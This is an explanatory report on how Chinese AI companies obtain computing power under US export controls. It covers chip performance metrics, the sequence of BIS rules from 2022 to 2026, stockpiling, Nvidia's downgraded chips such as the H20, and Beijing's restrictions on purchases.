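# How Chinese AI Firms Obtain Computing Power Under US Export Controls

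## The chips, the rules and the firms

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, which firms use to build and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, justifies the restrictions on military grounds, saying that models trained on such chips can help design weapons and run surveillance. Chinese firms have kept developing AI models by buying Nvidia chips before new rules took effect, buying weaker versions that the rules still allowed, renting chips in data centers outside China, and turning to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Some firms now also design their own chips.

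How much computing power, or compute, a firm gets by each route depends on both Washington and Beijing. Beijing has at times told Chinese companies not to buy American chips that Washington would have allowed them to buy. Two routes narrowed in November 2026. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Two days later, a US rule on renting compute abroad took effect.

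### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to multiply pairs of numbers and add the products to running totals, thousands at a time. This is nearly all the arithmetic that AI models need. A language model holds billions of numbers called parameters, and processing each token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

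To train a model, chips run text through it, measure how far off its predictions were, and adjust each parameter slightly. This takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, both ordinary sizes for 2024, therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of that period, peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a sustained 40 percent of that peak, one H100 would need about 500 years, and 4,000 would need six or seven weeks.

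The chips can do this only if they work as one machine. In a simple arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and reads a different share of the text. After every step, the groups have to combine their corrections to all 70 billion parameters, about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per correction, before any group can continue. Slow links make this exchange take longer, which leaves expensive chips idle.

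Inference, which means running the finished model for users, relies less on fast links between chips. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits in the memory of one H100. Larger models need a group of eight chips, or several dozen. To serve more users, a provider adds more groups, which can be in different cities. A popular service may well use more chips in total than the training run did.

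Arithmetic speed is therefore only one limit on a chip's performance. To produce one token for one user, the H100 in this example has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. At its memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Providers narrow the gap by serving many users with each read, but memory often still limits the speed. This is why high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, matters so much for inference, and why BIS put it under export control in 2024. The remaining limit is interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data, which constrains large training runs the most.

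### Measuring a chip

US law grades chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so one can get the score by multiplying the trillions of operations per second on a data sheet by the bit length of the inputs. For example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The score excludes speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the figures in Nvidia's advertising.

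For the H100, the calculation is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The table shows the results of the same calculation for four Nvidia chips, based on the company's published specifications for the versions that go into large servers.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
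| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 900 |

A chip's H100-equivalent is its total processing performance (TPP) divided by that of one H100. The unit lets analysts add up fleets of different chips, so 10,000 H20s count as about 1,500 H100s. It also helps them roughly gauge the size of policy changes. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, close to the factor of six that *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) gives for the step from the H20 to the H200.

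H100-equivalents leave out everything in the last two columns. An H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, but it would read the 70-gigabyte model from memory in 17.5 milliseconds, faster than the H100 does. An H200 counts as exactly one H100, although its memory is 43 percent faster. The unit also leaves out software and the share of peak speed that a cluster reaches in practice. These omissions matter most in comparisons with Huawei's Ascend chips, since Tang and Tran report that the H200 still leads them in software maturity, networking across large clusters and performance per watt. A total in H100-equivalents is a reasonable first estimate of training capacity, but it understates what an H20 can do in inference and probably overstates what Chinese chips can do.

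### The rules in order

In 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, the BIS list of organizations that may not receive controlled US goods without a license. In 2020 BIS extended the controls to foreign factories that use American technology to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The rules on AI chips for China as a whole came after these controls on Huawei.

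- October 2022: BIS required a license for chips that exceeded a limit on processing performance and also one on interconnect speed, a pairing that CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* traces to the belief that AI capability came from powerful chips networked in large numbers. The rule caught the A100 and the H100, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the interconnect test, as Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* explains, so that a TPP of 4,800 sufficed by itself. For chips below that line it added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip.
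- April 2025: BIS required a license for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2023 thresholds. It reversed course that summer.
- January 2026: BIS stopped presuming denial for exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and began to judge applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the ceiling at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, well above the H200 on both counts.
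- November 2026: BIS required a license for chips bound for any data center, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on November 19.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries, but it never came into operation in that form. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

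The rules depend on the chip, the country it goes to, where the company receiving it is headquartered, and how it is used. Suppose ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, wanted H100s in 2025. The H100 is over the threshold, so a shipment to Beijing would need a license because of its destination. A shipment to ByteDance's own site in Malaysia would also need one, because the company is headquartered in China. BIS would review both applications with a presumption of denial. The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy for shipments to China but kept that presumption for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

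If a Malaysian company buys the chips and rents them to ByteDance over a network, the buyer is not Chinese and the chips never enter China. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Remote access, the use of chips that stay in another country, was therefore lawful for most Chinese firms until BIS introduced the control on use in November 2026, which applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The same rule added a control on destination, with new license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

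### The firms

Four large internet companies do much of the buying. They develop models and also run cloud services and consumer applications, so they need much more compute for inference than a young model developer does.

- ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and runs the chatbot Doubao.
- Alibaba combines online retail with a large cloud business, and develops the Qwen models.
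- Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, develops the Ernie models, and has its own line of chips, Kunlun.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved licenses to ship 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures, which appear in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Approval did not guarantee a sale, and by mid-May Chinese firms had not bought a single H200 because their own government objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Nvidia later booked $2.4 billion from licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, before it stopped shipping.

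The specialist model developers are younger and smaller, and they lack the big firms' cloud businesses.

- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, used Nvidia's H800 for the language model that made it famous in January 2025. It optimized its later V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips.
- Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models.
- Zhipu develops the GLM models. BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so it faces restrictions that its rivals do not.
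- MiniMax develops language models and video generators.

Huawei, which belongs to neither group, designs the Ascend accelerators, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. It also sells cloud services and AI models in competition with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so a firm that moves from Nvidia to Ascend depends on a rival for its most important input. Brookings gives this as one reason why the large firms might still want Nvidia chips, and why some are designing their own. Supply is also a problem. Estimates that Tang and Tran cite imply that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million accelerators comparable to the H200 in 2026, well short of the number of chips that Washington approved in six months.

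### The supply channels in December 2026

| Channel | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled Nvidia chips | Firms still run the chips they bought before each rule. They cannot lawfully add to them without a US license. |
| Downgraded chips (A800, H800, H20) | Effectively closed. BIS has controlled the A800 and H800 since November 2023. It agreed to license the H20 in summer 2025, but Chinese authorities told firms not to buy it and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings. |
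| Licensed H200 chips | Halted. The US licensing policy remains in place, but Nvidia has stopped shipping and its sales forecast includes no more. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt is permanent, Ya Libnan reports. |
| Renting abroad | Restricted since November 19, but not yet cut off. Data centers that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese firms have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, according to Morrison Foerster. |
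| Chips imported without a license | Illegal under US law. Nobody has a reliable count. |
| Huawei and other Chinese chips | Open to Chinese buyers. Factory output and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limit the quantity. |
| Chips designed by the AI firms | Open, but each design needs a manufacturer. The November 2026 rule tightened the checks that chip factories must make on certain designers. |

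## Stockpiling Nvidia chips ahead of each rule

The simplest way for a Chinese firm to keep using Nvidia chips was to buy them before the United States stopped their sale. The export rules govern shipments, so the owner of a chip that has already reached a Chinese data center can run it until it fails. When firms expect a new rule, they order as many chips as they can afford and press Nvidia to deliver them in time. How many they get depends on Nvidia's supply and how soon the rule takes effect.

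A stockpile meets a company's needs for a limited time. An executive who says it will last another year means that it will cover growth in the company's training and user demand until then. After that, the chips still work, but the company has to turn customers away, train smaller models or find compute elsewhere.

### The A100s of 2021 and 2022

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, had the best-documented early stockpile. In 2021 it built a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 with 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best AI chip. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes about 1,250 servers with eight chips each. To save money, the company used the plug-in version of the A100, which delivered 83 percent of the speed of Nvidia's own servers at 60 percent of the price. Measured by TPP, the cluster equaled about 3,200 H100s.

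High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Yu Lili (于丽丽) in an interview for *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the fund bought chips mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He said it had built up gradually, from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. High-Flyer did not buy its A100s to get ahead of a rule, and they became a stockpile only when the United States stopped further sales. By mid-2022 only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned that many chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, so the five together would have held at least 50,000.

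Buyers had no official warning in 2022, so they had no time for a last-minute rush. On August 26, six weeks before the October rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 and H100 to China, "effective immediately", according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. Nvidia had booked $400 million in sales of these chips to China for that quarter, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. The government let Nvidia fill A100 and H100 orders from Hong Kong until September 2023, but only for customers outside China, according to TechTarget.

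### The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 a few months later. This time buyers could guess that Washington would ban these chips too. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, according to Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023), a reprinted Reuters story. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* adds that the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024 and that the companies placed the orders because they feared new restrictions. Nvidia played down the figure, telling Qian (2023), in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, that internet companies spend billions on data centers every year and often order many months ahead.

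The four firms probably never received most of the chips covered by the $5 billion. BIS announced the new thresholds on October 17, 2023, to take effect 30 days after publication. Nvidia tried to use this grace period to bring forward deliveries planned for 2024, but the government ended it on October 23, 24 days early, according to TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023). Nvidia had already completed its 2023 deliveries but faced the cancellation of more than $5 billion in Chinese orders for 2024, according to *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The four firms therefore seem to have received the 100,000 A800s (equivalent to about 32,000 H100s) and little of the rest.

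These orders were only part of what Chinese customers bought while the two chips were legal. CSIS calculates that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

### The H20 rush of early 2025

After the 2023 rule, Chinese firms turned to Nvidia's H20 chip. Fortune (2025) cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for about $12 billion. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing that year for a ban on the H20 too. "Every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance," an executive at one of them said in KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, reprinted from Nikkei Asia.

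The Information reported that Chinese companies placed at least $16 billion of H20 orders in the first three months of 2025. Nikkei Asia's sources put the orders at more than $12 billion and said the companies had asked for about a million chips, by the end of May if possible. On April 9 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 27, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and about $8 billion that it expected to lose in the following quarter. These add up to about $15.1 billion, which is consistent with the press estimates.

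So the orders look genuine, but Nvidia delivered only $4.6 billion of the $16 billion ordered. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, equates $16 billion with about 1.3 million H20s. At that price, $4.6 billion bought roughly 370,000 chips, or 56,000 H100-equivalents. H20 sales in 2024 averaged about $3 billion a quarter, so the rush raised deliveries by about half at most. Some of the increase was ordinary demand, as DeepSeek's models had become popular in January and Tencent began building them into WeChat in February.

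### How long the stocks lasted

Tencent, the first company to order the H800, has been the most open about its chip reserves. In November 2023, a month after the H800 ban, its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company could develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations", according to Deng's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*.

In May 2025, a month after the H20 halt, Lau again said Tencent had enough chips for a few more generations of models (Tom's Hardware, *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*). He said Tencent had trained models on a smaller cluster with very good results, which left more chips for future models. Tencent was also using its chips in businesses that generated immediate revenue, such as advertising and games (Caixin Global, *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite US Chip Curbs*, 2025). By August, Lau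 was making the more modest claim that Tencent had enough chips to train and upgrade "our existing models" (Li, *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*, 2025).

Other executives told the Financial Times in 2025 that stockpiled Nvidia chips would keep AI development going until early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had already begun testing other chips, and switching to them would take about three months.

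The shortage appeared before then in Tencent's cloud business, which rents compute to other companies. In November 2025 Lau said that Tencent had enough chips for its own use but that its cloud revenue would have grown faster with more. Sun reported that Tencent put its own needs first when chips ran short. Its capital spending in the third quarter was 12.98 billion yuan, 24 percent less than a year before, according to Longport. The drop is consistent with Tencent having money to spend but being unable to buy enough chips.

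Chinese AI development continued through early 2026, with DeepSeek releasing V4, for instance, even though Beijing had kept firms away from the H20 and no H200s had arrived. The executives' estimate may still have been about right, since firms were also renting chips abroad and buying Chinese ones. In June 2026 Brookings described Chinese models as months behind American ones because of limited compute.

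### What happens to the value of 10,000 H800s

Suppose a firm bought 10,000 H800s in 2023, the minimum that the consulting firm SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so the stock counts as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and it will still count as 10,000 years later. Suppose also that a leading training run in late 2023 needed all of them for three months. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimate CSIS cites, put the growth in computing resources for AI at 4.6-fold a year. If the need for compute kept growing at that rate, the stock would fare as follows:

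| Date | H100-equivalents needed for a three-month run | Share the stock covers | Time the run would take on the stock alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 10,000 | 100% | 3 months |
| Late 2024 | 46,000 | 22% | 14 months |
| Late 2025 | 212,000 | 4.7% | 5 years |
| Late 2026 | 973,000 | 1.0% | 24 years |

The largest American cluster in early 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s, 20 times the firm's stock of 10,000 H800s. Newer chips widen the gap. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100 by Nvidia's published specifications, so a competitor outside China could match the TPP of that stock with about 4,400 B200s.

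Better algorithms partly make up for this. Epoch AI estimated that they improved about threefold a year. At that rate, 10,000 H800s could do in late 2025 what would have taken 90,000 two years earlier. Efficient models also need far less computing power than the table assumes. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800-hours, which is less than 12 days' work for 10,000 chips. Tencent could therefore plausibly expect several more generations of models from a fixed stock of chips. However, its American competitors could use the same algorithms on many more chips.

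The count of 10,000 may also overstate the stock's computing power. Liang has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much compute to get the same results, which CSIS attributes to the H800's disadvantage in training large models. By that estimate, the stock was equivalent to only 2,500 to 5,000 H100s from the start. Its resale value probably held up better. When Yu suggested that chips lose 20 percent of their value a year, Liang doubted that they lost that much and called Nvidia's cards "hard currency".

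### Who could stockpile

Firms had to pay for a stockpile long before it earned any revenue. The 2023 orders imply a price of about $10,000 per A800, so 10,000 chips cost about $100 million before servers, networking and buildings. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could afford many times that, and they were large enough customers to ask Nvidia for faster delivery. High-Flyer, the exception among smaller buyers, invested about 1 billion yuan in Fire-Flyer 2. Liang said it got A100s before some cloud providers because it had tested and planned for the chip early.

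DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could use its parent company's cluster. Moonshot AI started the same year without such a parent, after sales of the A100 to China had ended. Young developers like Moonshot mostly have to rent computing power, which leaves them vulnerable when a cloud provider puts its own needs first, as Tencent did in 2025. As early as May 2023, Yu described the shortage of powerful chips at Chinese cloud providers as the most direct limit on generative AI in China.

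### The dispute over the early controls

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 set off an argument over whether the controls had worked. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied that DeepSeek had bought its A100s before the restrictions and trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule had mistakenly allowed. They argued that DeepSeek's success reflected badly designed controls, and that the corrected ones had not had time to take effect.

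The evidence favors Lin and Heim on the loose thresholds. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the rule, but it did not block them until October 2023. Lin and Heim argue that DeepSeek would have had to train on the much slower H20 if the government had acted sooner.

Advance notice seems to have weakened the controls on Nvidia chips less than those on high-bandwidth memory. Buyers of Nvidia chips officially got no notice in August 2022, six days in October 2023 and none in April 2025. They otherwise inferred what was coming from press reports and from Washington's habit of closing each gap in turn. Even so, Chinese customers bought far more during the long periods when a chip was legal than in the weeks before a ban. By contrast, Huawei stockpiled about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, according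 to IFP, between July 2024, when reports of a planned ban appeared, and December, when BIS imposed it.

The argument based on bad timing has since weakened. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) predicted that controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI. By then, the H800 had been off the market for two and a half years and the H20 for one.

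## Chips weakened for China and the reversals over the H20

A stockpile covers less of a firm's needs each year, so Chinese firms also wanted chips they could keep buying. From late 2022 until April 2025, Nvidia sold them versions of its A100 and H100 weakened just enough to fall outside the US rules. Nvidia reduced different specifications when BIS changed the ones it measured.

### Designing to the limits

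The October 2022 rule did not restrict chips whose links ran below 600 gigabytes per second, however fast the chips could compute. Nvidia therefore made the A800, an A100 with links that run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800's links also run at 400, compared with 900 for the server version of the H100. The Congressional Research Service says the speed was cut from 600 to 400 for both chips, but Nvidia's data sheet lists 600 only for the plug-in version of the H100.

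Nvidia slowed only the links inside a server, which usually holds eight chips. Data moves between servers over a separate, slower network. In DeepSeek's H800 clusters, this network ran at 400 gigabits per second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). That is 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, a quarter of what the weakened links could carry. DeepSeek also hid much of the delay when serving its models by splitting each batch of work in two, so that the chips could compute on one half while they exchanged data for the other.

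The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the chips they replaced, so both lost their exemption when BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* reports. Nvidia now had to reduce the chips' arithmetic speed, but it could restore their interconnect speed.

The new rule also set a lower tier beneath its main limit of 4,800 TPP. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping a chip to China if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Nvidia made it from the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100, with fewer cores switched on, so its density is about 2.9. The H20 therefore falls just short of the first test on TPP and the second on density. SemiAnalysis, which published the specifications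 in November 2023, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line".

The table compares the server versions of the five chips. The A100 and H100 figures come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and the H20 figures come from Tom's Hardware and Guru3D.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) |
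|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 990 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 990 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |

### Why the H20 is poor for training and good for inference

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed and 119 percent of its memory bandwidth, so how well it compares depends on how much arithmetic a task requires for each byte read from memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates the point above which a chip is limited by its arithmetic speed rather than its memory bandwidth. This is 74 operations per byte for the H20 (296 trillion operations per second divided by 4.0 trillion bytes per second) and about 590 for the H100. The cut to the H20's arithmetic speed therefore barely matters for tasks that require fewer than 74 operations per byte,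 but the H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 on tasks that require more than 590.

A chip answers a user in two stages, which these limits affect differently. It first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode).

If the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier is stored at 8 bits per parameter, each parameter takes up one byte. In decode, the chip reads each parameter and performs two operations with it for every user it is serving. With 20 users, the chip performs 40 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth still limits both chips and the H20 is slightly faster. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the two chips are equally fast at about 44. With 100 users, the H20 needs 47 milliseconds to produce a token for each of them, while the H100 still needs 21.

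Two things move that crossover in the H20's favor. First, the chip also has to store and read a record of each user's conversation, which takes up memory but needs little arithmetic. After loading this model, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left for these records and an H100 has 10. Second, models like DeepSeek's V3 send each token through only 8 of 256 blocks of parameters, called experts. Each expert therefore handles about one token in 32, so about 1,200 users would have to share a read before the H20's arithmetic became the limit for that part of the model.

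Prefill, by contrast, is limited by computing speed. A 2,000-token prompt requires about 4,000 operations per byte, far more than either chip can perform in the time it takes to read a byte from memory. At peak speed, the H100 would process the prompt in 0.14 seconds and the H20 in 0.95. Training also handles thousands of tokens at once, so the H20 is at a similar disadvantage there. The training run that would take 4,000 H100s six or seven weeks would take 4,000 H20s about ten months, assuming both chips reach the same share of their peak speed.

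A firm with both H20s and H800s could use the H20s to generate responses (decode) and keep the H800s for processing prompts (prefill) and for training. DeepSeek already ran the two stages on separate groups of H800s, with 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode. Eugene Lee, a Hong Kong engineer quoted by KrASIA, said that many large Chinese models depended for training on H100s and H800s bought earlier.

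Published estimates of the H20's value for inference differ widely. SemiAnalysis put it more than 20 percent ahead of the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also gives it a 20 percent advantage in peak tokens per second, and a 25 percent shorter wait between tokens when the chip serves few users at a time. KrASIA puts the H20 at only 20 percent of the H100's inference capability. The first two estimates fit decode, the stage that generates the output, with small groups of users. KrASIA's is closer to what one would expect for long prompts, where arithmetic speed is the limit, but it is misleading as a general figure.

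The H20 is still an odd design for inference, because Nvidia had to fit it to the rules. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) used a performance model to compare 180 variations of the chip, each serving 64 requests on a model with 8 billion parameters. The variation with the best value had a third more processing units and four stacks of memory instead of six. It was 1.33 times as fast as the H20 at about three-quarters of the cost. However, at the same clock speed it would have a TPP of about 3,160, above the 2,400 threshold. The rule limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, which pushed Nvidia toward a chip with more memory than this workload could use well.

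### The license requirement of April 2025

The license requirement that cut short the buying rush on April 9, 2025, covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing of May 2026. Nvidia could therefore no longer avoid the controls by pairing limited processing power with fast memory, as it had with the H20.

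Nvidia could not easily sell H20s elsewhere, since customers outside China could buy better chips. It first expected to lose $5.5 billion (the figure Brookings uses) on unsold stock and on parts it had agreed to buy, but eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion.

The largest Chinese customers had prepared for the halt. An executive at a company that supplies ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia that both companies were "very calm" and had not changed their plans to build more data centers that year. Meanwhile, Chinese data center companies sped up their tests of Huawei's Ascend and other domestic chips.

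Nvidia also began work on replacements. According to the Congressional Research Service, in May 2025 it planned chips based on the newer Blackwell generation, with GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, instead of HBM. One of them became the RTX Pro 6000D.

### Washington's reversal and the 15 percent arrangement

In July 2025 the Commerce Department said it would license the H20 after all, along with AMD's comparable MI308. The first H20 licenses followed in August. Brookings reports that President Trump defended the decision by calling the chip "obsolete". That description fits the chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth.

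On August 10 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in return for the approval. Nvidia wrote in its May 2026 filing that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent or more, but that the government had never published a regulation to that effect.

The arrangement may also have been unlawful. The Congressional Research Service points to the clause of the US Constitution that forbids taxes on exports, and to a statute that bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses. Some former officials also objected that the government was negotiating over national security decisions in return for money or trade concessions, which earlier administrations had refused to do. Little money was at stake, because hardly any sales followed. Fifteen percent of all the revenue Nvidia had earned under the H20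 licenses by early 2026 would be about $9 million. When Washington later licensed the H200, it collected its share through a 25 percent import tariff instead.

### Beijing tells firms not to buy

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, about alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any built-in vulnerability. In its filing, Nvidia linked the Chinese government's questions to bills proposed in the US Congress that would require security mechanisms in exported chips. By August 12, Bloomberg had reported that Chinese authorities had urged domestic firms to avoid the H20.

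On September 15, 2025, China's antitrust authority published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms under which the authority approved its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Those terms required Nvidia to treat Chinese customers fairly, and the authority held that Nvidia discriminated against them by offering the weakened chips that US rules required.

That same month, China's internet regulator effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Congressional Research Service. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators had banned imports of that chip and the H20 by December.

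Security concerns, though possibly real, do not explain this sequence well, because the restrictions soon extended to a different chip. IFP attributes the bans to a wish to promote domestic chips. Beijing may also have been bargaining. The Congressional Research Service notes that China was pressing Washington at the time to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, and suggests that the complaints about the H20 could help Beijing obtain better chips or technical disclosures.

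Beijing could also exclude such chips less visibly, through a government plan that endorses standards for accelerators in new and renovated data centers. The standards are based on computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 would do badly on the second measure because its computing performance is low relative to its memory bandwidth. Nvidia warned in its May 2026 filing that the authorities could apply the plan in a way that made it impossible to design a qualifying chip.

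### H20 revenue by quarter

| Period | H20 revenue | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average quarter of 2024 | About $3 billion (from analysts' estimates) | Nvidia needed no license |
| Quarter to April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Washington required a license from April 9 |
| Quarter to July 27, 2025 | None from China, about $650 million elsewhere | Washington promised licenses in July |
| Quarter to October 26, 2025 | About $50 million | Washington issued licenses from August, but Beijing discouraged purchases |
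| Quarter to January 25, 2026 | About $10 million | Chinese import ban in force by December |

Nvidia (2025) reported the sales outside China in the July quarter. For the next quarter, the market research firm TrendForce cites Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, as saying that large orders never materialized because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China. The last figure comes from subtraction. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Nvidia's annual report, puts all H20 revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million, so Brookings is slightly wrong that Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal. At the 2024 price of around $12,000 each, $60 million would buy about 5,000 chips, half the number of A100s that High-Flyer installed in 2021.

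### The argument over selling weakened chips

Supporters of the sales want Chinese firms to remain dependent on American technology. Engineers write their programs for CUDA, the software layer of Nvidia's chips, and moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes time and money. A firm that can buy adequate Nvidia chips has little reason to move. Huawei then loses revenue and the customers who would find and fix faults in its software. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out.

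Events before April 2025 fit this argument fairly well. Huawei was already selling Ascend chips, yet Chinese firms bought about a million H20s in 2024 and tried to buy as many again in early 2025. Events after the halt also fit it. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which Chinese executives expected to spend 46 percent of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30 percent, and said that H20s were becoming harder to find. But the survey covered only 60 executives in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, so it may not describe the large AI developers.

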